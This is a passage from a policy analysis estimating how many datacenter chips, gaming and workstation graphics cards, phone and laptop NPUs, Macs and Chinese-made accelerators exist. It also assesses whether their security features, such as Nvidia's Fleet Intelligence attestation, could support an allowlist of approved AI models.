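Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, hardly affects the count yet. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia recently began shipping Rubin chips but had recorded no sales of them by the end of July 2026.

The difference between the two kinds matters most for Hoppers, which made up more than half of Nvidia's installed GPUs at the end of 2025. A Hopper has the keys to sign a report, but it can use them only if its owner runs it in confidential-computing mode. Under a rule that relied on Fleet Intelligence, Blackwells would therefore provide signed reports, while Hoppers would provide only ordinary monitoring data. About 1.6 million of the Hoppers are H20s and H800s, versions that Nvidia made for China. Counting them as able to attest assumes that Nvidia left the feature in.

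It is unclear whether Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainiums and AMD's Instinct chips can sign a report that an outside party could check. This uncertainty matters less for TPUs and Trainiums while they stay in Google's and Amazon's own datacenters, where the companies can inspect them. But a regulator who wanted proof independent of the owner would need a signature from the chip or from security hardware closely tied to it.

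### How Fleet Intelligence works

Of the systems now in operation, Fleet Intelligence comes closest to checking Nvidia GPUs remotely. It is free, and Nvidia presents it mainly as a way to find faults and idle machines. Early users included the cloud companies Lambda and IREN.

A datacenter operator first installs a small program, called an agent, on each GPU server. The agent registers the server with Nvidia's cloud service and then streams telemetry to that service, including power use, temperature, workload, memory errors, and driver and firmware versions. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code so that operators can see what it collects. The agent only reads data and does not change the server's settings.

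On Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, the agent also requests a signed attestation report once a day or when the operator asks for one, and Nvidia's attestation service checks the report against its reference firmware values. A dashboard then shows the operator whether each GPU passed. Since version 1.5, operators can also request an inventory report digitally signed by Nvidia, which they could give to an auditor.

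The signed evidence is harder to fake than the telemetry. The agent runs on a server the operator controls, so the operator could in principle alter the readings before they reach Nvidia. Forging a GPU's signature would require that GPU's secret key. Hoppers and older GPUs send no signed evidence through the service, so Nvidia has only telemetry for them.

A valid signature shows that a genuine GPU produced the evidence, but not where the GPU is. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence verifies location as well as identity, but didn't explain in its announcement how the tool estimates location. The dashboard groups servers at the same site into "compute zones". Operators used to create these zones by hand, but since version 1.4.1 the agent has assigned them automatically.

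One way to check a chip's location independently is to time its replies to computers in known places. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. That could rule out a distant country but not a neighbouring one, and network delays often make the limit much looser.

Fleet Intelligence cannot enforce an allowlist. Its agent collects data about the machine but doesn't identify the models running on it. An operator can also remove the agent with a single command. Nvidia would see that the server had stopped reporting, but the GPU would keep working.

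### The November 2026 requirement

Fleet Intelligence was voluntary until late 2026. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require the service for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) based outside the United States. The stated purpose is to let these customers prove the identity and location of their GPUs in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that handles export controls.

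The announcement followed growing pressure over Nvidia chips reaching China. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that earlier in November the bureau had begun to require licences for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped it get approval, but he worried that the new rules would slow sales to honest customers. His willingness to adopt the tool suggests that neoclouds may also comply willingly, since they depend on Nvidia and on export licences for their next chips.

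Nvidia also disclosed that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 datacenter GPUs. This figure should be compared with the number of Nvidia GPUs installed rather than the total in H100e. Nvidia had about 10.4 million GPUs in use at the end of 2025, so 100,000 would be about 1% of them. If Nvidia kept its 65% share of sales in 2026, roughly 18 million were installed by early December, and the service would cover about 0.6% of them.

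The requirement could raise that share considerably, but most GPUs would remain outside it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If Nvidia's GPUs follow the same pattern, about 3 million of the 18 million are in other countries. Many of those are in American companies' foreign datacenters or belong to owners that are not neoclouds, though some foreign neoclouds also have GPUs in the United States. The requirement therefore probably covers well under 3 million GPUs. The number also depends on whether Nvidia applies the rule to GPUs that the neoclouds already own.

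### How many chips are at each level

The table sorts the world's datacenter chips into the four levels of coverage, with a separate row for chips whose ability to attest is unclear.

| Level | End of 2025 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No attestation | 1.2 to 1.3 million | About the same |
| Able to attest | 9.3 million | About 17 million |
| Attesting | Unknown | Perhaps 100,000 or fewer through Fleet Intelligence, plus an unknown number in confidential clouds |
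| Enforcing | None known | None known |
| Unclear | About 11 million | At least 12 million |

The most reliable figures are the 1 million Amperes and 5.9 million Hoppers, which come directly from Epoch AI's sales estimates. The number of Ada Lovelace cards in the top row is inferred from one analyst's forecast and an assumed price. The total able to attest at the end of 2025 is the Hoppers plus 3.4 million Blackwells, about 0.9 million of which are inferred from fourth-quarter computing power. The December 2026 figure depends on the assumptions about sales growth and Nvidia's share, so it could easily be several million too high or too low.

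The number of accelerators that attest is the least certain figure. Nvidia's count of 100,000 may include Hoppers and older cards that the service only monitors, so the number sending signed reports could be much smaller. There appears to be no public count of GPUs in confidential-computing mode. Even if a million were in that mode, only about one in 18 of Nvidia's GPUs would be attesting this way, mostly to cloud customers rather than to a regulator.

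The unclear row consists of TPUs and chips from Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Its figure for December 2026 is a minimum, because it adds only the TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the second and third quarters. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page puts third-quarter shipments at roughly 800,000, up about 65% from the quarter before. If none of the chips in this row can attest, the number without attestation would be more than 13 million instead of a little over 1 million. Google and Amazon own most of these chips, so they could probably resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing what their chips can sign.

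## How many gaming and workstation graphics cards can run these models?

About 200 million desktop graphics cards are in use worldwide, and roughly 165 million of them have at least 8 GB of memory, enough for a small open-weight model. Better models need more memory, and only about 41 million cards have at least 16 GB, 5 million at least 24 GB and 1 million 32 GB. Together the cards have the computing power of about 17 million H100s, roughly a third of what datacenters have. Gaming cards don't support remote attestation, so nearly all of this hardware has the lowest level of coverage.

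There is no public count of cards in use, so these estimates use sales figures for the number of cards and a survey of gamers for how much memory the cards have.

### How many cards are in use

Jon Peddie Research, which tracks the graphics market, estimates that makers shipped 44.8 million add-in cards (graphics cards that plug into a desktop PC) in 2025 and 11.2 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Peddie, 2026, *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*). They shipped 12.5 million in the second quarter of 2026, up 10% from the first, for a total of about 35 million in the first nine months of the year.

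Shipments were lower in 2024. TechPowerUp gives Jon Peddie Research's figures for the first two quarters as 8.7 million and 9.5 million cards, and the firm's *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Down in 3Q24* (2024) gives 8.1 million for the third. If the fourth quarter was similar, the year's total was about 35 million. That brings total shipments between January 2024 and September 2026 to about 115 million cards.

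The number of cards in use depends on how long they last as well as how many are shipped. Many buyers are replacing an old card, which may be resold, stored or scrapped. If sales in earlier years matched those in 2024, four years of sales would total about 160 million cards and six years about 230 million. The six-year figure is probably somewhat low, because sales boomed in 2021.

Jon Peddie Research also forecasts how many graphics cards will be in use, but its forecasts vary widely. In December 2024 it expected 119 million by 2028. By mid-2026 it expected 193 million by 2030 (*Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*). Compared with the firm's sales forecasts for the same years, these figures imply that a card stays in use for roughly four to five years.

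Many cards last longer than that. Valve, which runs the Steam game store, surveys its users' computers every month and lists the most common graphics chips. In the September 2026 list, 22% of the desktop cards were models launched in 2019 or earlier, although shops kept selling some of those models for years (Valve, 2026).

The same list gives a second estimate of the total number of cards in use. Models launched since January 2025 made up 24% of the desktop cards in August and 31% in September. Makers shipped about 80 million cards between the start of 2025 and September 2026. If three-quarters of those were the newer models, the total in use would be about 250 million using August's share and 195 million using September's. A central estimate of 200 million, with low and high cases of 150 million and 250 million, fits both methods.

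### How much memory the cards have

Valve's survey also reports graphics memory directly, but those figures are unreliable. In the September table, 7.4% of PCs have 24 GB or more, but the cards with that much memory in Valve's own list of models add up to only 1.8%. The table also puts another 1% of PCs at 22 GB, though no company has sold a 22 GB gaming card.

Much of the excess probably comes from computers without a separate graphics card, whose graphics chips borrow main memory. HotHardware's *Why Steam's 16GB VRAM Milestone Tells Only Part Of The GPU Story* (2026) suggested this when 16 GB became the most common size in the survey, at 25.9%, even though most of the popular cards had 8 or 12 GB. According to Tom's Hardware, Valve had admitted earlier in 2026 that it misreported the memory of some cards.

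TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) reports that the 16 GB share fell by 9.28 points in November, while the 8 GB and 12 GB shares each rose by about 8 points, with no matching change in the list of models. Judd (2026), in *Steam Hardware Survey*, thought this looked like a sampling error or a change in detection. The change may partly be a correction, because HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026) gives the new 24 GB share as 2.3%, much closer to what the list of models implies than September's 5.5%.

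The list of card models is a better basis for an estimate, because most cards' names indicate how much memory they have. September's list covers desktop cards in about two-thirds of the surveyed PCs. Three of the models, including the popular RTX 5060 Ti, come with either 8 or 16 GB, and a few older ones come with either 8 GB or a smaller amount. The central estimate assumes an even split for each of these models.

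Multiplying each share by the number of cards in use gives the following totals. The last column shows roughly the largest model that fits with 4-bit weights and a fairly short context.

| Memory | Share of cards | Low case (millions) | Central (millions) | High case (millions) | Largest model (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB or more | 82% | 119 | 165 | 214 | 8 billion |
| 12 GB or more | 44% | 58 | 88 | 123 | 14 billion |
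| 16 GB or more | 21% | 23 | 41 | 66 | 20 billion |
| 24 GB or more | 2.7% | 3 | 5.3 | 10 | 27 billion |
| 32 GB | 0.6% | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 40 billion |

The low and high cases differ in the shares as well as the number of cards. In the first three rows, all the ambiguous models are assumed to have the smaller memory in the low case and the larger memory in the high case. The ranges for the last two rows are based on judgment, with 2% to 4% of cards at 24 GB or more and 0.4% to 1% at 32 GB.

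The survey could overcount or undercount these large cards. It covers only Steam users who agree to take part, and gamers tend to own better cards than people with office desktops. But people who buy an RTX 4090 or 5090 for AI work may never install Steam. The survey also records only the card with the most memory in each PC, even if the PC contains several.

The mix of countries also affects the results. In September, the share of users with Steam set to Simplified Chinese rose 7.4 points to 31%, and the RTX 5070's share of PCs rose from 3.6% to 5.9%. The card's share was back to 3.7% by November. The share of PCs with 24 GB or more of graphics memory was 1.9% in August and 1.8% in September, so that part of the estimate doesn't depend much on the month.

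Epoch AI found that models that run on a gaming card trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months, but it assumed the card was an RTX 5090. Only about one in 175 desktop graphics cards is an RTX 5090, so most owners can run only smaller, weaker models if the whole model has to fit on the card.

Mixture-of-experts models loosen that limit because they still run at a useful speed when part of the model sits in main memory. A PC with an 8 GB card and 32 GB of main memory can hold a 30-billion-parameter model of this kind at 4 bits. HardverFokusz.hu reports that 37% of surveyed PCs had 32 GB of main memory in November. The number of PCs that can run a model of that size is therefore probably well above 41 million, the number of cards with at least 16 GB.

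Gaming laptops add to these totals, since the shipment figures cover only desktop cards. Valve's list has about one laptop with a separate Nvidia GPU for every five desktop cards, which would mean about 42 million laptops. Around 26 million of those have at least 8 GB of graphics memory, but hardly any have 16 GB.

### Computing power compared with datacenters

Converting the cards to H100-equivalents requires their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's advertised figures for its newest gaming cards are too high for this purpose. Nvidia rates the RTX 5090 at 3,352 trillion operations per second, but that is its speed in 4-bit arithmetic with a shortcut that skips zeros. Its 8-bit speed without the shortcut is a quarter of that, or 838 trillion, compared with 1,979 trillion for an H100.

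| Card | Memory | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 | 12 GB | 102 | 0.05 |
| RTX 4060 | 8 GB | 121 | 0.06 |
| RTX 5070 | 12 GB | 247 | 0.12 |
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | 450 | 0.23 |
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 661 | 0.33 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 838 | 0.42 |

Weighted by the September list, the average desktop card comes to about 0.087 H100e and has about 10.4 GB of memory. For 200 million cards:

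200 million × 0.087 ≈ 17 million H100e

200 million × 10.4 GB ≈ 2.1 billion GB

The cards' estimated total computing power ranges from about 10 million to 22 million H100e. The low end assumes 150 million cards and a lower average of 0.07 H100e per card, since cards outside Steam may be older.

The next table compares these totals with the datacenter stock. The datacenter memory figures are rough. The 2025 figures are based on an assumed average of 100 GB per chip, since an H100 has 80 GB, a B200 has almost 200 GB and many TPUs have only 16 or 32 GB.

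| Hardware | Chips or cards (millions) | H100e (millions) | Memory (billions of GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop cards, late 2026 | 200 | 17 | 2.1 |
| Of these, with 16 GB or more | 41 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Datacenter chips, end of 2025 | 21 | 20 | About 2 |
| Datacenter chips, early December 2026 | At least 30 | About 50 | 4.5 to 5 |

At the end of 2025, desktop cards may have nearly matched datacenters in computing power and memory. A year later they have about a third of the computing power and less than half the memory. The difference will probably keep growing. Peddie forecasts that yearly card shipments will fall to 33.6 million by 2028, and in the third quarter of 2026, card shipments dropped 9.9% while shipments of datacenter GPU boards rose 29%.

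Both trends are happening because AI datacenters are taking a growing share of memory production, which makes graphics cards more expensive (Peddie, 2026, *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise*). Some gamers bought early to avoid the price increases and now have no reason to buy again. Card makers may also hold memory sizes steady for longer, which would slow the growth in cards with 16 GB or more.

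The totals overstate what anyone could do with the cards as a group. The cards sit in millions of separate homes, and internet connections are far too slow for them to work together like one datacenter. Gaming cards also run at half speed when they add up results at the higher precision developers normally use for training. For an allowlist, the number of cards that can each run a useful model matters more than their combined computing power.

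### Workstation cards and small AI computers

Workstation cards are professional versions of gaming cards. Engineers, film studios and AI developers buy them for their larger memory. Nvidia's RTX 6000 Ada has 48 GB, and its successor, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, has 96 GB. The newer card can hold a 120-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, which doesn't fit on any gaming card.

Workstation cards with at least 48 GB of memory don't appear in Valve's list of common models, and Nvidia doesn't publish how many it sells, but its revenue gives a rough limit. Nvidia earned about $1.9 billion from professional graphics in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. If half of that came from these cards, at $5,000 each, the company sold about 190,000 that year. Five years of sales at that rate would put about 1 million in use. Half is probably too high, because businesses also buy many cheaper cards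 with less memory, but Nvidia's professional sales have grown since.

Small desktop AI computers have even more memory for their price. Nvidia's DGX Spark has 128 GB, which its CPU and GPU share, and several companies sell similar machines with AMD processors. Apple has sold desktops with up to 512 GB. A DGX Spark can read 273 GB per second from memory, so a model with 120 billion parameters, 5 billion of them active, could generate at most about 109 tokens per second on it.

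There appears to be no public count of these machines either, but they need a separate estimate. A million DGX Sparks would add about 128 million GB of memory, nearly as much as all the gaming cards with 24 GB or more, but only about 125,000 H100e of computing power. A regulator who counted computing power would hardly notice them, although each could run models that no single gaming card can hold.

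Businesses buy most workstation cards, often in bulk and with support contracts, so sellers are more likely to know where the cards are. Small AI computers are harder to trace because individuals can buy them from ordinary shops.

### What security gaming cards have and lack

Modern gaming cards already protect their firmware. Nvidia signs its firmware with a secret key, and when the card starts, a small processor on the chip checks the signature before running the code, a process called secure boot. AMD's Radeon cards have a security processor that does a similar job. An owner therefore can't easily replace the firmware with an altered version. Nvidia once relied on this protection to slow cryptocurrency mining on its gaming cards.

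Secure boot protects only the manufacturer's firmware. Once the card is running, it performs whatever calculations the PC sends it, and nothing checks the weights of an AI model. The owner also controls the PC's operating system and driver, so if Nvidia put an allowlist check in the driver, owners could keep an old version or modify the new one. A check in the signed firmware would be harder to remove, but it would still have to distinguish model weights from other data.

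Gaming cards also lack remote attestation. Nvidia offers neither confidential computing nor Fleet Intelligence for its GeForce gaming cards. AMD's server CPUs can attest to the protected virtual machines they run, but AMD has no public equivalent for Radeon gaming cards. Anti-cheat software in some games uses a security chip on the motherboard to check that the PC started up with genuine system software, but this check does not produce a signed report from the graphics card.

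Nvidia may have left confidential computing off its newest gaming cards for commercial reasons. It supports the feature on the server version of the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, which uses the same chip design as the RTX 5090. The RTX 5090 might therefore contain some of the necessary circuits, but disabled. Nvidia does not appear to have said whether it does, or whether each gaming card leaves the factory with the secret key that attestation needs. Even if every RTX 5090 could be upgraded, the other 99% of desktop cards would still lack attestation.

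About 200 million desktop graphics cards are known to lack attestation, compared with only about 1.2 million datacenter chips.

### Why manufacturers can't list the owners

Nvidia and AMD make the GPU chips, but other companies build and sell most of the cards. Board makers such as Asus and MSI buy the chips, add memory and cooling, and ship the finished cards to distributors. The distributors supply shops and PC builders, which sell to the public. Each company usually knows only its own customers, so Nvidia usually has no sales record of the person who uses the card.

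Some records do identify users. Buyers may register a card for its warranty, and Nvidia's software can collect information from PCs where people install it. But these records cover only some owners, and they go out of date when someone sells a card or the PC that contains it. For a full register, shops would have to record each buyer and private sellers would have to report each resale, much as many countries require for cars.

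Aarne and Petrie propose an international registry that would cover chip factories, large datacenters and the most powerful AI chips. For chips outside the registry, they would look for people who stockpile legal hardware to build large clusters.

That approach suits rules on training, which takes a great many chips. It works less well against someone who only wants to run or fine-tune an open-weight model because, as Aarne and Petrie note, a few chips are enough to break rules on those activities. Holding Kimi K3's weights takes 44 RTX 5090s, or one in every 25,000 in use, and a buyer could get them from several shops without any seller noticing an unusual order.

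## What can the neural processors in laptops and phones run?

Most recent phones and laptops can run an open-weight model of a few billion parameters. Far fewer machines, mainly Macs, have 64 GB or more of memory shared by all their processors, and these can run models over ten times as large. Many of these devices contain a neural processing unit (NPU), a small low-power processor for AI. But the device's GPU or CPU can usually run the same models and generate text about as fast, so an allowlist that applied only to NPUs would achieve little.

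Phones also have more of the features an allowlist needs than gaming cards do. Most already have secure boot, run only signed apps and can prove both to a remote server. But these checks don't cover model weights that an app downloads after installation.

### What an NPU adds

A neural processor (NPU) multiplies tables of numbers, as a GPU does, but uses less power and is less flexible. In a phone, it sits on the same chip as the CPU and GPU and shares their main memory. Manufacturers advertise its speed in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second. *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (Cai, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested four Android phones and measured 16 TOPS of 8-bit arithmetic on the NPU of one, a Xiaomi 15, about six times as much as on its GPU.

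That figure is a good guide to how fast the phone can read a prompt. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 billion operations per token, so 16 TOPS should be enough for about 1,100 tokens per second, and the phone reached 1,021. The speed of writing the answer depends on memory bandwidth. The phone has to read about 3.5 GB of weights for each token, so the NPU wrote only 13.6 tokens per second.

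The table gives the best speeds that Cai and colleagues measured on each of the phone's processors, using Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B at 4 bits.

| Processor | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Reading a prompt (tokens per second) | Writing an answer (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | 57 to 60 | 58 | 13.2 |
| GPU | 57 to 60 | 142 | 12.7 |
| NPU | 40 | 1,021 | 13.6 |

The NPU also has a faster route to memory, which carries up to 74 GB per second. This route is harder to program, but it probably explains how the NPU keeps up with the CPU and GPU. The version of the model that gave the NPU its small lead also rounded its intermediate results, which made it about 20% worse on a standard measure of text prediction. On a newer phone, the OnePlus 15, the same model wrote 14.3 tokens per second on the CPU, 13.4 on the GPU and 16.8 on the NPU. With smaller models, the CPU was usually fastest.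 The test conditions were also good, with a cool phone, the screen off and no other apps running.

TOPS are also a poor guide to how fast laptops can generate text. Qualcomm's Snapdragon X Elite, a chip in many early AI laptops, has an NPU rated at 45 TOPS and reads 135 GB per second from memory. Apple's M4 Max has an NPU rated at only 38 TOPS but about four times the memory bandwidth, so it can generate text about four times as fast.

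The amount of memory matters too, and long conversations use a lot of it. Yemets, Yaroshevych and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon*, calculated that Qwen3-4B needs a KV cache of about 4.8 GB for a context of 32,768 tokens, more than twice the size of its weights at 4 bits. The cache and weights together would leave an 8 GB phone almost no memory for anything else. Some newer small models store much less per token. Two in the paper, with about 3 billion parameters each, need only 0.3 to 0.5 GB for the same context.

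### Why a rule on NPUs alone would miss most use

If an allowlist blocked a model on the Xiaomi 15's NPU, the owner could run it on the GPU or CPU. The phone would then take about 7 seconds on the GPU or 17 on the CPU to process a 1,000-token prompt, instead of 1 on the NPU, but it would generate the answer at nearly the same speed.

Even the NPU's advantage with prompts depends on the software. *When NPUs Are Not Always Faster* (2026) found that on Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 the CPU read prompts faster than the NPU. Cai and colleagues tested a phone with the same chip and found that the CPU was three times as fast as the NPU with llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running models. With Alibaba's MNN software, the NPU was more than twice as fast as the CPU. The llama.cpp code used only the NPU's vector unit, not its faster matrix unit.

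People who run models on their phones therefore often don't use the NPU. *Efficient On-Device Diffusion LLM Inference with Mobile NPU* (2026) reports that phone NPUs are often idle while ordinary language models run. One reason is that NPUs are awkward to program. *Lever* (2026) explains that they typically run a model only after software has compiled it into a fixed sequence of operations. On Apple's devices, the system component Core ML determines whether part of a model can run on the NPU, according to *Efficient Mixture-of-Experts LLM Inference with Apple Silicon NPUs* (2026).

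This preparation step would be a convenient place to check models against an allowlist, because the manufacturer's software processes each model before it runs. But a check in Qualcomm's compiler would miss models run through llama.cpp, which uses its own open-source code to reach Qualcomm's NPU.

A regulator would also have to define an NPU. Apple (2026) says that every GPU core in its newest desktop chips contains a "Neural Accelerator", while Apple's *Mac Studio* page lists a separate 32-core Neural Engine, the company's name for its NPU. A rule that covered only the Neural Engine would miss the GPU, which most local AI software on Macs uses.

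### How many AI PCs and AI phones are in use

Manufacturers sell devices with NPUs as a separate category, so market researchers count them. *Power the Future with an AI-Enabled Workforce* (Huang, 2026), a brief from the research firm IDC sponsored by the chipmaker AMD, defines an AI PC as any PC with an NPU. By that definition, manufacturers shipped about 53 million AI PCs in 2024 and 99 million in 2025. Another research firm, Gartner (2025), projected 77.8 million for 2025, or 31% of all PCs.

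IDC expected 149 million AI PCs in 2026 and Gartner 143 million, but memory prices then rose sharply, and both forecasts now look too high. In February, Gartner (2026) forecast that total PC shipments would fall 10.4% over the year. Computer Weekly's *Gartner: Memory price hikes set to hit PC market growth* quotes Gartner analyst Ranjit Atwal as saying that AI PCs would not reach half of the market until 2028. Together, these figures imply fewer than about 113 million AI PCs in 2026. The market has since weakened further, and IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) reports that third-quarter shipments were 20.1% lower than a year earlier.

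There appears to be no public count of AI PCs in use. Adding about 100 million for 2026 to IDC's earlier figures gives roughly 250 million shipped in three years, most of which should still be working. That total excludes older machines with NPUs, such as the Macs sold with Apple's own chips since late 2020.

AI phones are more common. Counterpoint Research's *GenAI Smartphone Share to Rise to 45% of Global Shipments in 2026* (2026) puts "GenAI-capable" phones at 36% of shipments in 2025 and forecasts 45% of 1.08 billion for 2026. That is about 450 million phones in 2025 and 490 million in 2026. Counterpoint's earlier *Global GenAI Smartphone Cumulative Shipments Surpass 500 Million* counted 500 million cumulative shipments by the third quarter of 2025 and projected 1 billion a year later. The newer figures suggest the total passed 1 billion around autumn 2026.

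That is perhaps a fifth of all smartphones. TelecomLead's *Global Smartphone Installed Base Grows 2% in 2025* reports that people now replace their phones after nearly four years, which at about 1.25 billion shipments a year would mean almost 5 billion in use. *Active Installed Base* (Pathak, 2026) reports that nearly one in four is an iPhone, so there are probably over 1 billion iPhones. Apple (2026) reported more than 2.5 billion active devices in January, but that figure includes its other products, such as watches.

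These categories understate the coverage gap because they leave out devices without a fast NPU. By IDC's count, manufacturers shipped 171 million PCs with no NPU in 2025, and many of those can run a small model on the CPU. IDC also applies the label "GenAI PC" only to machines with at least 40 TOPS, a threshold that doesn't measure how large a model they can hold.

### Machines with 64 GB or more of shared memory

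In Macs with Apple's own chips, the CPU, GPU and NPU share a single pool of memory, called unified memory, so the GPU can use most of the computer's memory for a model. The DGX Spark and some PCs with AMD chips share memory in a similar way.

*GreenBench* (2026) found that a MacBook Pro with 48 GB of memory comfortably ran 4-bit models of up to about 30 billion parameters. This limit is cautious, because the weights of a 30-billion-parameter model take up only 15 GB at 4 bits. A dense 70-billion-parameter model would also fit, at 35 GB, but the laptop could generate at most 8 tokens per second with it.

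Larger Macs compete with servers on memory. Apple's Mac Studio desktop with the M5 Ultra chip reads its memory at 1,200 GB per second, about two-thirds as fast as an RTX 5090, and can have many times as much of it. Apple advertises up to 512 GB, but in September 2026 only versions with up to 256 GB were on sale, according to Tom's Hardware's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review*, which tested a 256 GB version that cost $12,299. Owners can link several Macs by cable, and six of that version would have 1,536 GB in total, just enough for the weights of Kimi K3. The links are far slower than the machines' own memory.

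Measured speeds vary widely within this class. Yemets and colleagues ran a 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B at about 57 tokens per second on an M2 Pro, a 2023 chip for laptops and small desktops, and at about 157 on the M3 Ultra, the M5 Ultra's predecessor. Lawton's *Mac Studio M5 Ultra vs M3 Ultra* (2026) reports 114 tokens per second on the M5 Ultra with a 125-billion-parameter model. This was almost certainly a mixture-of-experts model, because a dense model of that size at 4 bits could not exceed about 19 tokens per second on that chip.

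Macs are still much slower than datacenter chips. An H100 reads about 3,350 GB per second from memory, six times as much as an M4 Max, although *Native LLM and MLLM Inference at Scale on Apple Silicon* (2026) calls the M4 Max's memory bandwidth comparable to that of high-end datacenter GPUs. Methods that speed up datacenter GPUs also don't always help Macs. In speculative decoding, a quick method such as a smaller model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. Developers have reported speedups of two to six times on server GPUs, but all six versions that Yemets and colleagues tried made the Macs slower.

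A Mac's speed on dense models rises in proportion to its memory bandwidth, as *Silicon Showdown* (2026) found with a 70-billion-parameter model. For mixture-of-experts models, processor design matters more, and a newer mid-range Mac can be better value than an older top model, so buyers don't always need the most expensive machine to run a large model at a useful speed.

Apple sells roughly 25 million Macs a year but doesn't publish how many it sells with each memory size. If 1% to 3% of them had at least 64 GB, which is a guess, five years of sales would include about 1 million to 4 million such Macs. They could be nearly as numerous as the 5 million gaming cards with 24 GB or more, and each Mac can hold a much larger model.

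### What phones already check

Secure boot protects only the firmware on a gaming card, but on an iPhone it covers everything up to the operating system, iOS. iOS then starts only programs signed with an Apple-issued certificate. Android phones check the operating system similarly and require every app to carry its developer's signature.

Both systems also offer remote attestation. With Apple's App Attest, an app creates a secret key in the phone's security processor, and Apple certifies that the key belongs to a genuine copy of the app on a genuine Apple device. The phone then signs reports with this key, and the app's server can check them. Google's Play Integrity service lets an app's server check whether the phone is a certified Android device and whether the app matches the version in Google's store. Android phones can also sign a certificate that records the operating system's version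 and whether the owner has unlocked the startup checks.

Banks and game companies already use these reports to block altered phones. Phones that can produce such reports would count as attesting by the standard applied to datacenter chips.

But the reports identify the operating system and the app, not the model. If a developer includes the weights in the app, the app's signature covers them, but apps such as PocketPal AI let users choose an open-weight model and download it after installation. The phone treats that file as data. Apple's store rules restrict apps from downloading new code, but weights contain no instructions for the phone to execute. The approved app supplies all the code, which is the same whether the weights come from an approved model or from one whose refusals someone has removed.

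A model stored on the phone also runs without authorization from a server, so there is no service to withhold from a phone that fails the test.

### What an operating-system update could add

Apple and Google could require apps in their stores to compare a model's hash with an approved list before loading the model, and could reject apps that skip the check. Hashing the 4 GB of weights in an 8-billion-parameter model takes only seconds. The rule would probably stop most casual use, but not people who install apps from outside the stores. Android allows this directly, and an iPhone owner can sign an app with a free developer account but must re-sign it every seven days. Since llama.cpp is open source, anyone with some technical skill could build an app without the check.

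An update could also put the check in the operating system. The check would be easiest to add to the software that prepares models for the NPU, but apps could avoid it by using the GPU or CPU. To cover those too, the system would have to recognise model weights among all the other data that apps load, because blocking every unlisted file would also block photos and games. An app could also encrypt its weights and decrypt them in memory, so the system would need to inspect the memory of running apps.

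That would draw strong privacy objections. In 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with a list of known child abuse images before uploading them to its cloud. Critics warned that governments could demand additions to the list, and Apple abandoned the plan the following year. An allowlist for models would raise the same worry about who controls the list.

A software update could add the check to many phones quickly. Counterpoint Research reports that more than 250 million older phones had received some generative AI features through updates by late 2025. After updating, iPhone owners usually can't return to an older version, because Apple stops signing old versions. But owners who wanted to avoid the check could decline the update. Android updates also depend on each phone's manufacturer.

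Some Android makers also let owners unlock the phone and replace its operating system. Cai and colleagues chose Xiaomi phones partly because they are easy to root, or take full control of. A rooted phone might fail a bank's attestation check, but it would still run any model that fits in its memory.

### Why PCs are harder to restrict

PCs have some of the same security features as phones, but their owners can turn them off. A Windows PC normally checks the signature on its operating system at startup, and most newer ones have a security chip that can attest to which software started. The owner can disable the startup check and install Linux. Windows may warn about a program without a known signature, but usually lets the user run it.

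Macs are also open, even though Apple makes both the chip and the operating system. A Mac checks its system software at startup by default, but the owner can relax that check and can also run programs Apple has never reviewed. An allowlist delivered through phone updates could therefore reach over a billion devices that run small models but miss the few million Macs and PCs that run much larger ones.

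Apple chooses to keep the Mac open, and the hardware doesn't force that choice. Many iPads contain the same M-series chips as Macs but block unsigned programs, as iPhones do.

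## How many AI chips does China make for itself?

By the end of 2026, Chinese companies will have made more than 4 million AI accelerators, with the computing power of about 2 million H100s. That is roughly 4% of the world's datacenter total. Huawei supplies most of China's share. A shortage of fast memory limits output more than anything else, and analysts disagree about how soon Chinese factories can end it. American chipmakers don't control the firmware or software on these chips, so only China could make the chips enforce an allowlist.

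### Output from 2024 to 2026

Most of the analysts Epoch AI drew on for its Huawei figures put 2024 shipments of the Ascend 910B at 400,000 to 450,000, although the Financial Times reported only 200,000. Estimates for 2025 differ more. Bernstein, an investment research firm, expected 700,000 Ascends, while the US Commerce Department expected 200,000. Epoch AI estimates 800,000 and suggests the department may have counted only chips with no foreign parts.

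The last column of the table is based on Epoch AI's assumption, in its study of Huawei's production, that Huawei supplies 80% of the computing power of Chinese-made chips.

| Year | Huawei chips | Huawei H100e (90% interval) | Cambricon chips | All Chinese makers, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 450,000 | 180,000 (130,000 to 240,000) | 25,000 | About 225,000 |
| 2025 | 800,000 | 530,000 (450,000 to 620,000) | 110,000 | About 660,000 |
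| 2026 | 1.5 million | 880,000 (at most about 1.4 million) | 500,000 (target) | About 1.1 million |

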